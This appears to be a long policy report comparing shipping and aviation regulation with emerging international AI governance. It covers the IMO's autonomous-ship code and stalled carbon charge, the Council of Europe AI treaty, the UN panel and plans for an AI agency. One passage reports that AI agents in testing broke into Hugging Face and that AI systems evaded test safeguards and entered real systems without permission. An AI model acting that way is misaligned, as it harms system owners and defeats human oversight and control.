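The committee plans to collect evidence from governments and companies that use the code, and to base a binding version on that evidence. In May the working group ran out of time to design this "experience-building phase", so the committee left the task to its December session. Japan had proposed a standard feedback form, and South Korea had proposed a three-stage plan similar to the one the IMO used for its treaty on ballast water.

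Governments intend to start work on the binding code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 as part of SOLAS, and have it enter into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group admitted that 2032 was ambitious and that it might have to revisit the 2030 target.

### How the carbon charge would work

Shipping produces nearly 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The IMO's members first voted on a resolution about ships' carbon dioxide emissions in 1997. In 2011 they adopted energy efficiency standards for new ships, and in 2023 they set a target of net-zero emissions by about 2050.

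The Net-Zero Framework was meant to turn the target into binding rules through amendments to MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships. It would apply to ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce more than 85% of shipping emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). The framework would limit the greenhouse gases released per unit of energy in a ship's fuel, counting emissions from making the fuel as well as burning it. It would set two limits, one stricter than the other, that both tighten over time, and ships that exceeded them would have to pay.

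Suppose the looser limit is 90 grams per megajoule and the stricter one is 80. Emissions between the two limits cost $100 a tonne, and emissions above the looser limit cost $380. A large ship uses a billion megajoules a year, roughly the energy in 25,000 tonnes of fuel oil:

| Emissions per megajoule | Tonnes charged at $380 | Tonnes charged at $100 | Annual charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 grams | 5,000 | 10,000 | $2.9 million |
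| 85 grams | 0 | 5,000 | $0.5 million |
| 80 grams | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

The money would go into a fund that rewarded ships using very clean fuels and helped developing countries. The Maritime Executive's *Trump Takes Aim at IMO and the Net Zero Framework* puts the expected revenue at $10 billion to $15 billion a year.

### From approval to adjournment

The IMO's environment committee approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. The United States did not attend. Under MARPOL, formal adoption needs two thirds of the parties present and voting. The April vote was 80% in favor (63 of 79), so the same votes in October would have been enough to adopt the draft.

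The American government campaigned against the framework over the following months, calling it a "global carbon tax on Americans". Shortly before the October meeting, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy warned that countries supporting the framework could face sanctions, tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions on their crews. They also threatened sanctions against individual officials.

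On 17 October governments voted for a Saudi motion to adjourn for a year. Global Trade Review's *Momentum on landmark IMO net-zero deal “fading” after talks postponed* reports 57 votes for, 49 against and 21 abstentions. If every government that backed the delay had voted against the framework, it would have had only 46% support. But some of them might have voted for it, since several undecided governments chose the delay to avoid taking sides.

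The threats probably changed some votes, but nobody can say how many, because the two votes were on different questions and the Americans had missed the first. Some opposition also came from countries with their own shipping interests. Greece, Cyprus and Malta threatened to break with the rest of the European Union, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Will Stick With the IMO* (2026).

### The attempt to bring back express acceptance

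The United States also tried to change how the rules would take effect. On 15 October its delegation proposed that governments be required to accept the framework explicitly after adoption, according to a document that the IMO supplied, reported by Wittels (2025) in *Washington Moves to Weaken IMO Climate Plan with Last-Minute Rule Change*. MARPOL permits this, but its members normally use tacit acceptance, under which silence counts as consent.

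*The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipping association BIMCO, reports that many states supported the proposal and others firmly opposed it. Members were close to voting on it when Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn, so the committee never decided. Explicit acceptance concerns what governments must do after the vote, though The Maritime Executive mistakenly described it as a rule that proposals need a clear majority.

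The change could have defeated the framework even if two thirds of governments had adopted it, because ministries could have blocked it by doing nothing, as they did with the fire safety amendments of the 1960s. The draft also set fixed dates, and ships were due to start recording their fuel use under the new rules on 1 January 2028. BIMCO pointed out that some duties might have begun on paper before the rules were in force.

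Tacit acceptance had risks for supporters too, because states with large enough fleets could still have stopped the framework by objecting after its adoption. Liberia and Panama both opposed it.

### The second postponement

In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to end consideration of the framework. At the committee's spring session, 55 countries spoke in favour of the framework and 51 wanted to reopen or weaken it, according to DatamarNews' *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain*. This was a count of speakers, not a vote, but 55 out of 106 is far below two thirds.

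By November several opposing delegations were also arguing that MARPOL's annex on air pollution could not legally include compulsory payments, as Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports. The IMO's lawyers had earlier advised that it could, if the parties agreed.

The committee had reserved 4 December for a vote but used the day to keep negotiating. It produced an outline for a compromise but adopted nothing. The outline would replace the two limits with a single one that would split in two at an unspecified later date, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). It would also let companies meet their obligations by investing in projects to cut emissions instead of paying into the fund. Because these investments could earn a return, a company might profit from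 missing its target.

If governments choose an alternative, they will have to approve the text in April 2027 before adopting it that October, as Arab News reports. The rules could then enter into force in 2029, and ships might have to start meeting the fuel standard in 2030, according to WSOC-TV (2026). Tuvalu's transport minister, Simon Kofe, said his country was ready to take the matter to international courts.

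### Why one negotiation succeeded and the other stalled

| | Autonomous ships | Carbon charge |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Owners who choose the technology | Most large ships that burn ordinary fuel, and their customers |
| Where the money goes | Equipment, training and certification | An international fund |
| Position of the United States | Describes itself as a leader in the talks | Threatened supporters with sanctions |
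| Legal force | Voluntary, with binding rules planned | Binding from the start |

These differences all favoured the same outcome, so comparing the two cases can't show which mattered most, but a third rule helps. The text that governments shelved in October 2025 also included limits on air pollution from ships in the north-east Atlantic. Governments separated these limits from the framework and adopted them in spring 2026, as IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026) reports. Ships in that area will have to burn cleaner, more expensive fuel or clean their exhaust. The same committee could therefore still impose costs on shipowners, at least in one region, when no money went to an international fund and no major power fought the rule.

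The fund seems to have been central to the American objection. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in 2026 that there would be "no global taxes" while he was in office. But removing the charge might not satisfy the United States, which also opposed mandates and limits on any type of fuel in its March submission.

Voting rules explain less here than in the talks on autonomous weapons, where Russia could block an agenda by itself. No single government has a veto at the IMO, so the United States had to persuade or frighten others, and it could use its large market and its control over visas to do so. An AI agency that decided by majority vote would be open to the same pressure. A levy on AI developers to pay for such an agency would be especially vulnerable, since much of the money would come from American firms.

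The code's easy adoption is also less impressive because the code is voluntary, whereas the carbon rules would have bound governments. A fairer comparison will come when governments try to adopt the binding code and have to agree on training, liability and which autonomous ships may enter their waters.

### Fifteen years from review to binding rules

| Stage | Dates |
|---|---|
| Reviewing existing treaties | 2017 to 2022 |
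| Writing the voluntary code | 2022 to 2026 |
| Gathering experience and writing the binding code | 2026 to 2030 |
| Waiting for tacit acceptance and entry into force | July 2030 to January 2032 |

Even if governments keep to this schedule, tacit acceptance will take up only the last 18 months of the process. An AI agency that copied tacit acceptance would save little time if its members took 13 years to reach the vote. Frontier AI changes within months, so detailed rules written at this pace would describe systems that developers had long since replaced.

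Voluntary rules partly address this worry. Shipbuilders and governments could start using the code five and a half years before the planned binding version, and the committee can revise it without waiting for governments to accept an amendment. Goal-based rules also go out of date more slowly because they don't name a particular technology. But someone has to judge whether a designer has met the goal, and a flag state without enough experts may accept the designer's word.

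Nine years is still a long time to spend on a voluntary text, and an AI agency would have to work much faster. It would also learn mostly from the firms that chose to take part, which may be the more careful ones. Shipping has some protection against firms that stay out, because an autonomous ship that ignores the code must still comply with SOLAS, and a port can detain it if it does not. No worldwide safety treaty gives governments a similar power over a frontier AI developer that ignores a voluntary code.

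## 2019 to 2026: AI principles, the first AI treaty and the United Nations forum

Like the IMO's code for autonomous ships, the first international agreements on AI in general were voluntary. Governments began adopting statements of principle in 2019 and finished the first AI treaty in 2024. Human rights law also began with principles and moved to treaties, so its history is a rough guide to how far AI principles might become binding law.

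### The OECD principles and UNESCO's recommendation

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in May 2019. All 36 members and six other governments accepted them. Under the principles, anyone who develops or runs an AI system should make sure it benefits people, respects human rights and works safely, be open about how it works, and answer for the results. Governments should cooperate with one another, fund research and help workers adapt. In June 2019 the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from this text. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

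UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a longer Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It asks governments to assess how AI systems affect human rights, and advises them on education, the environment and other areas of policy. It also says that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that people should not, as a rule, leave life-and-death decisions to AI. The United States was not a UNESCO member at the time. China joined in adopting the text, although its police already made heavy use of facial recognition.

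*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, describes these two texts as the landmarks among hundreds of sets of AI ethics principles. Neither is binding. The European Union's AI Act and the 2024 treaty both copy the OECD's definition of an AI system almost word for word, which is the clearest sign of the OECD's influence. Firms including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have also published answers to an OECD questionnaire about a related G7 code of conduct, but the OECD doesn't verify the answers. UNESCO has helped dozens of governments assess how ready they are to regulate AI. This shows that officials use the texts, but there is much less evidence that the texts have changed what developers or police forces do.

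### What the first AI treaty requires

The Council of Europe, the 46-country organisation behind the European Court of Human Rights, began work on an AI treaty in 2019. It invited the European Union and 11 non-member countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan but not China, to take part. The Council adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024 (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024) and opened it for signature in Vilnius that September.

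Suppose a city uses software to pick out benefit claims for fraud checks. Because the city is a public authority, the treaty applies in full. Under Article 16, the national government must have measures to identify and reduce the software's risks, including tests before first use where appropriate. Under Article 14, a claimant who loses her benefits should have access to enough information to contest the decision, and an effective way to complain to an authority.

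These duties leave governments a lot of discretion. A government must provide remedies only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations", and it carries out the principles in a way that suits its own legal system. It must consider whether to ban uses of AI it thinks are incompatible with human rights, but it need not ban any.

If a bank uses similar software to refuse loans, the claimant's position depends on her country. Article 3 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) obliges every party to "address risks and impacts" from private companies. A party can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to those companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second.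 The European Union will apply the treaty to companies through its AI Act. Parties can change their declarations at any time.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises this arrangement as unclear, which matters because private firms develop and run so many AI systems. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private activity to limit the treaty's effect. "Exemption" is slightly too strong, since no party may ignore its companies, but a government that does very little can still argue that its measures are appropriate.

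Article 3 also contains three real exclusions:

- **National defence** lies outside the treaty altogether.
- **National security** activities need not follow the treaty, though they must be consistent with international law, including human rights law.
- **Research and development** on systems that are not yet available for use is excluded, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

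Intelligence agencies therefore keep their existing human rights duties but are exempt from the new ones, such as documenting a system so that people can challenge its decisions. The research exclusion matters more for frontier AI, because supporters of a limit on development want rules that apply while a firm trains a model, and this treaty mostly starts to apply when the firm releases the model.

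Each party must set up independent oversight at home and report on its work within two years of joining. These reports go to a conference of the parties, made up of government representatives, whereas reports under the UN human rights covenants go to independent experts. The treaty does not provide for a court or an international complaint procedure.

Under Article 28 of the Council of Europe's AI treaty, an amendment needs the acceptance of every party. In the 1960s, governments could not get even two thirds of the parties to a shipping treaty to accept new fire safety rules. The AI treaty's broad wording will go out of date more slowly than a technical standard, and its preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues. But its amendment procedure is still one of the slowest available, even though the technology it covers is changing fast.

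### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The treaty takes effect at least three months after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch database listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the European Union, so the treaty cannot have been in force in December 2026.

The European Union ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), 20 months after signing it. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU's ratification counts toward the five required, but not toward the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so the three will probably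 have to come from the 15 members outside the EU that have signed, such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, discusses two reasons for the delay. Ratification can require a parliamentary vote, legal reviews and new legislation, which takes time even when nobody objects. Governments may also be wary of the conference of the parties, which would begin to interpret the treaty's vague terms once the treaty was in force. The article draws on the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the treaty "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal, so governments can improve their reputations by signing and put off the obligations.

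Jimoh's description fits the record so far, but 27 months is not long for a treaty. The European Convention on Human Rights, which the same organisation opened for signature in 1950, took 34 months to enter into force. The EU's ratification is also weak evidence of whether governments will accept new burdens, because the AI Act already bound its members. By Downs and colleagues' standard, a treaty has little depth for a party that can carry it out through existing law. Ratification by a country that had to pass new laws would be stronger evidence.

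### How closely AI law follows the human rights path

| Step | Human rights, worldwide | Human rights, in Europe | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | 1948 | 1948 | 2019 and 2021 |
| Treaty opened for signature | 1966 | 1950 | 2024 |
| Ratifications needed | 35 for each covenant | 10 | 5 |
| Entry into force | 1976 | 1953 | Not by December 2026 |

Governments took five years to get from AI principles to a treaty, compared with 18 years from the Universal Declaration to the UN human rights covenants. But the covenants were open to countries that disagreed deeply about rights, while mostly like-minded governments negotiated the AI treaty. The European human rights convention is a closer match. It followed the Universal Declaration by less than two years and provided for a court, which the AI treaty does not.

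AI law is developing as human rights law did within Europe, but with weaker enforcement. Globally, it still consists of principles. The countries with the most frontier developers are the least committed. The United States signed the first AI treaty in 2024 but has not ratified it, and China has not signed. Countries that did not help negotiate the treaty can join only after it enters into force, and only if every party agrees to invite them.

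### The United Nations panel and the Geneva meeting

In the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024, governments promised a scientific panel and a worldwide dialogue on AI. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which limits them to non-military AI.

The panel has 40 members, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 over American objections. The panel's mandate is "strictly scientific" and non-political, according to the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, so it assesses evidence and leaves rule-making to governments.

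The panel's preliminary report of 1 July warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities (United Nations, 2026). It covers seven areas, including trends in AI science, uses in health and education, and effects on the economy (UN News, *'The science is here'*, 2026). According to Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded, the co-chairs presented the report as a common baseline for all governments, not just those of the few countries where firms develop AI. The Global Network Initiative reports that some campaign groups thought it emphasised opportunities too much and was not specific enough about harms. The panel plans to publish its first full report in 2027.

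Five days later the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. The United Nations (2026) named Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia as its co-chairs. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports that it drew more than 3,000 people over two days, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. Secretary-General António Guterres said it gave "every country a seat at the table", according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

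The outcome was a summary by the two co-chairs. They saw "emerging convergence" on four points, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

1. AI could do a great deal for development, but countries must weigh its opportunities against its risks and build their own capacity to use it.
2. Gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
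3. Everyone involved must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

A government could agree with all four points without changing any law. The points contain no safety standard, no duty to report incidents, no limit on development and no plan to negotiate a treaty. They are also the co-chairs' reading of the discussion, so they don't commit the governments that attended. The next meeting is due in New York in May 2027.

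*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) still calls the meeting an important attempt to bring different groups together while opportunities to do so are shrinking rapidly. Most earlier talks on AI did involve small groups of mainly rich countries. But participants at a Geneva event on human rights and AI complained that multilateral forums rarely make clear how outside contributions affect the results, according to another Global Network Initiative report.

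The UN panel's findings go to a meeting that cannot adopt rules, whereas ICAO's experts draft standards that its Council can adopt. The panel may still be useful if governments later negotiate, because they will already have agreed on whose evidence to consult.

### Shany's case for an AI bill of human rights

Yuval Shany, a law professor who once chaired the UN committee on civil and political rights, wants governments to settle which rights people have when others use AI on them. In *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill* (Shany, 2025), he argues that most existing AI texts are either too general or too technical. A principle such as "be transparent" doesn't tell a hospital what it owes a patient, and detailed product rules seldom mention human rights. He proposes a text between these two levels, built around seven principles. He examines subjects including data protection,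 bias, manipulation, access to AI systems and the role of humans in decisions.

He gives several reasons why older treaties are not enough. They were written mainly to restrain governments, whereas private companies design and run much of the AI that affects people. Some large AI companies have human rights policies, but these are very general and seldom include an independent complaint procedure. Human rights bodies usually wait for a victim to come forward, but a person whom software has ranked lower for a job may never find out. It can also be hard to identify a person responsible for an algorithm's mistake, which weakens the right to a remedy.

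Shany recommends starting with a non-binding text. Companies could write its standards into their own policies, and internal or outside reviewers could check whether the companies comply. Campaigners could then demand specific changes. The Universal Declaration gained influence in a similar way, through constitutions and courts, but Shany also relies on companies. A company can usually drop a voluntary policy, whereas courts can enforce a constitution against a government.

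Many human rights lawyers are reluctant to write new rights. The rights to privacy, equality and a fair trial already cover AI, and courts have applied them. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped the government from using the SyRI system to look for benefit fraud, because it violated the right to privacy. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for using facial recognition to find and arrest a peaceful protester. If governments announce that people need new rights against AI, officials may argue that the old rights did not protect people from it. Lawyers also worry about "rights inflation", in which each new right makes the older ones seem less important.

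Shany answers that human rights law has always adapted. A 2006 treaty, for example, spelled out in detail what existing rights require for people with disabilities. He also argues that asking judges to stretch old treaties to cover every new problem can overload those treaties. The Council of Europe's negotiators addressed the danger of dilution in Article 21 of the AI treaty, under which nothing in the treaty limits rights that people already have under other laws or agreements.

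Such a clause protects existing rights in court, but it can't stop governments from agreeing to weaker wording when they reopen a subject. For example, the freedom to change religion was clearer in the 1948 Declaration than in the 1966 covenant. The objection is therefore strongest for government surveillance, where claimants have already won cases under existing rights and a new negotiation could produce weaker wording. Shany's case is stronger for private companies and for harms that people cannot see, because older law offers less help there. An AI bill of rights limited to these gaps would carry less risk than one that restated all existing rights.

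### A framework convention with protocols

Villalobos and Maas observe that many plans for AI institutions rely on loose comparisons with existing bodies and include little detail about what the founding treaty would contain. They propose a framework convention, in which states first agree on broad duties and set up the institutions, then add protocols with specific rules. The alternative is a separate treaty for each problem, with no common institutions to develop the rules afterwards.

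This method has a mixed record. The 1985 framework convention on the ozone layer required very little, but it led to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which governments later made much stricter. The 1992 climate convention led to the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, but the United States never ratified it, and global emissions kept rising. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is also called a framework convention and has no protocols yet.

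Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that many framework conventions have been ineffective. They therefore recommend a hybrid that would cover AI broadly but also include, from the start, firm obligations and ways to carry them out on issues where states already agree. But states usually agree first on whatever requires least of them. Judging by the four points from Geneva, those issues now seem to be help for poorer countries and protection for children, so limits on frontier AI would have to wait for a protocol.

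Starting with easier subjects could still be worthwhile, because a secretariat and regular meetings would already exist if a disaster made governments willing to do more. Much would then depend on the voting rule for protocols. The convention on conventional weapons also combines a framework with protocols, but it requires consensus, which has held up rules on autonomous weapons for years. A framework convention that let two thirds of its parties adopt a protocol would avoid that deadlock, but the United States and China could still refuse to join it.

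## 2023 to 2026: plans for an AI agency modelled on aviation and shipping

A government loses nothing by staying out of an AI treaty unless other countries penalize it. In aviation and shipping, countries do this by turning away aircraft and ships that don't meet the rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar arrangement for AI. Governments would create an International AI Organization to certify countries, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI with uncertified ones.

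### How the certification of countries would work

The organisation would work with national regulators to write minimum standards for frontier AI. It would then judge whether each country had put the standards into law and could enforce them. The plan is called jurisdictional certification because each certificate covers a whole jurisdiction, a territory with its own laws and regulators. National regulators would still license and inspect developers. The scheme would not cover military AI.

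The model comes from the audits of governments by ICAO and the IMO, and from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which assesses how well countries prevent money laundering and lists those that do badly. The FATF checks 11 practical outcomes as well as the text of a country's laws. Trager and colleagues wanted the AI organisation to do something similar.

Under one plan, an international organisation would certify countries rather than inspect firms, partly because of trade secrets. A government with leading developers might fear that rivals would use international inspectors to learn how its firms build their models. National regulators could also act faster against violations. Countries that could not afford a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their firms for them.

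To win a certificate, a country might have to require licences for three things:

- **Frontier models.** A developer planning to use more than about 10²⁴ calculations to train a model would submit its plans first. The developer or an outside evaluator would assess the risks, and the regulator would check that the training ran on the declared hardware.
- **Firms that train such models.** They would have to show good security and a record of following the rules.
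- **Data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips.** Operators would account for every chip they bought, refuse unlicensed developers and report customers who trained frontier models.

Certified countries would enforce all this by limiting trade. They would ban imports of any product whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country. They could also stop exporting AI chips and models to uncertified countries.

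Suppose Maravia has a certificate and Tessaly does not. Orrin, a developer in Tessaly, earns $500 million a year, $400 million of it in Maravia. Meeting the standards would cost Orrin $60 million a year. When Maravia bans Orrin's products, Orrin would pay the $60 million to get back in, but it can't buy a certificate. It has to move to Maravia or persuade Tessaly's government to pass a licensing law and hire inspectors. A Tessalian carmaker that used Orrin's system to design its brakes can't sell those cars in Maravia either, so it lobbies for the law too.

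If Orrin instead earns $460 million at home and only $40 million in Maravia, the ban costs it less than the standards would. Unless it needs Maravian chips, it then has no reason to want the law. This is a serious weakness because most frontier developers are in the United States and China, which both have huge home markets.

Certifying countries also fails to distinguish careful firms from careless ones. A careful developer in Tessaly loses its customers in Maravia, while a careless developer in Maravia keeps its customers as long as the national regulator looks competent. The Boeing 737 MAX entered service around the world because other governments trusted a competent regulator that had made a mistake.

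Trager and colleagues suggested that a country should have to write the trade bans into its own law to get a certificate, which aviation does not require. Governments usually hesitate to punish a violator because each would prefer that others do it. Under this rule, the bans would apply automatically, and a government would have to act to avoid enforcing them. If one large market left, however, others might follow and the bans could collapse.

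They also cite 2022 research that found treaties with trade or financial penalties were more likely than others to achieve their aims. This supports the plan, though Downs and colleagues would caution that governments may attach penalties mainly to rules they already want to enforce.

Governments already limit exports of AI chips, but they use these limits for strategic bargaining as well as safety. An article listed in Just Security's *AI & Emerging Technology* notes that the Trump administration greatly relaxed its controls on chip exports to the United Arab Emirates, and that it is unclear what the United States got in return. A certificate would have little value if a country could get the same chips through a private deal.

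### Four kinds of institution

In the same year, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) listed the jobs that international bodies might do for AI and grouped them into four institutions. Trager was an author of both papers.

| Institution | Its job | Precedents | Closest equivalent by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what scientists know about risks and benefits | The UN's climate science panel | The UN scientific panel on AI |
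| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance | ICAO, the nuclear agency, the FATF | None |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | A proposed UN fund and a commission on access |
| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers and computing power together for safety research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | A network of national testing institutes |

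Governments have made the most progress on science. Besides creating the UN panel, they have linked their testing institutes in a network. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) calls this network one of the most tangible results of the AI summits. The institutes compare ways of testing models, but they don't share a laboratory with its own researchers and computers.

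Work on access has barely started. Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, reported in July that the proposed fund would not exist before September and that it was too early to discuss amounts. The UN also launched a commission whose members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese firm ZTE. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, the commission is meant to widen access and build trust, and has no power to regulate. China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, list among China's contributions to a framework centred on the UN.

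Nobody has created the proposed body for setting and checking AI safety standards. Ho and colleagues expected it to have trouble attracting members and keeping its rules up to date.

### The proposals of September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models. Two months later, on 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal at the UN in New York. The text, on the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), notes that AI systems have recently evaded test safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission. The signatories made three requests:

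1. Companies should accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access.
2. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution to set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI systems cross agreed levels of capability.

Twenty-two people signed the appeal at its launch. They represented 20 countries and the European Commission, because two were from Finland and one was the Commission's president. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* incorrectly counts 22 states. The countries represented included Canada, Germany, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that nobody signed for the United States,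 China, Britain or France.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea of an institution, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). But the appeal uses the weak verb "explore", binds nobody, sets no capability levels and, as DCNews notes, does not ask anyone to slow down. It covers standards, incident reports and verification, but not limits on development, which governments disagree about most.

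The sponsors had different forums in mind. Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, told Politico that he would prefer a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the plan just because the UN ran it. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, hoped that the smaller G7 and G20 groups would take it up.

The IAEA is the main alternative to ICAO as a model, and Völkerrechtsblog has also published a case for copying it. The IAEA sends its own inspectors to nuclear sites and can refer violations to the UN Security Council, whereas ICAO mostly audits governments and leaves penalties to other states. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA could check developers directly, but countries with leading developers would have to let foreign inspectors in.

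Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and UN human rights chief, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the agency that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, also published an essay that month. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) points to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that governments have managed before. Robinson was more cautious about precedents in November. According to Infobae's *Mary Robinson reclama una gobernanza internacional de la IA* (2026), she said no exact model exists for AI and called for safety, transparency and eventually a system linked to the UN.

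Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to accepting such evaluators and that Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised to do the same. Shipowners can dismiss a classification society that is too strict, and the evaluators would be more reliable if AI companies could not dismiss them in the same way.

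Altman and Amodei also briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an IPS Journal article by a former chief of staff at the OECD, criticises the briefing because Yoshua Bengio was the only speaker from outside industry and the member governments. It argues that the Council should have discussed the Finnish and Norwegian proposal.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

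The American government chose voluntary measures at home and direct talks with China. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. The companies accepted internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, according to the Associated Press. Like the IMO's voluntary code for autonomous ships, the accord has no legal force, but the IMO has a date for making its code binding.

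Four days before that, the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, but the Trump administration uses it for AI in general.

In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US-China dialogue on AI had begun. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the two governments were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* gives the same account of his speech.

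Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement.

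An unwritten understanding is weaker than a declaration because neither side has a text to cite. The incident channel is more promising because it requires little of each government, and both benefit if it prevents one from mistaking a runaway AI system for an attack. But Trump also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which seems to rule out an agency with binding powers while he is in office.

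### Which features would work for AI

Supporters of an AI agency usually borrow only particular features of ICAO or the IMO. Each feature worked in aviation or shipping because of conditions that may not hold for AI.

| Feature | What made it work | Does AI meet the condition? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical annexes | Most rules helped everyone coordinate, and experts could measure compliance | Partly. Incident forms and test methods fit, but limits on training do not | ICAO maintains more than 12,000 rules this way |
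| Opt-out | States had to declare a difference, and others could then refuse the aircraft or crew | Not yet. No country issues a safety certificate for AI that others could refuse | Articles 38 to 40 of the Chicago Convention |
| Audits of states | Governments had regulators to audit, and failing cost their airlines money | Partly. Many countries have no regulator for frontier AI | Thailand and Mexico reformed after failing |
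| Market exclusion | Ships and aircraft had to arrive somewhere, and their owners needed the market | For chips and data centres, yes. For online services and copied models, only in part | Ports enforced tanker equipment rules, but tankers that avoid those ports escape them |
| No-blame incident reports | Law protected witnesses, and states agreed on what an accident was and who investigated it | No, but governments could create these conditions | Annex 13 |
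| Tacit acceptance | Most states wanted the rule, and inattention caused the delay | For test methods, yes. For limits, no | Fire rules stalled without it, but it could not rescue the carbon charge |
| Reciprocity | Each side could see a violation, judge whether it was deliberate and respond in kind | For very large training runs, perhaps. For misuse of a finished model, no | Morrow's ranking of the laws of war |

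No-blame incident reports look like the easiest feature to adopt early. They need neither a world agency nor a ban on trade, and a government could change its own law to protect engineers who report failures. Finlay compares making AI policy today to regulating road safety without speed limits or crash tests. Shared incident reports would supply some of the missing measurements, which would later make technical annexes and audits more useful.

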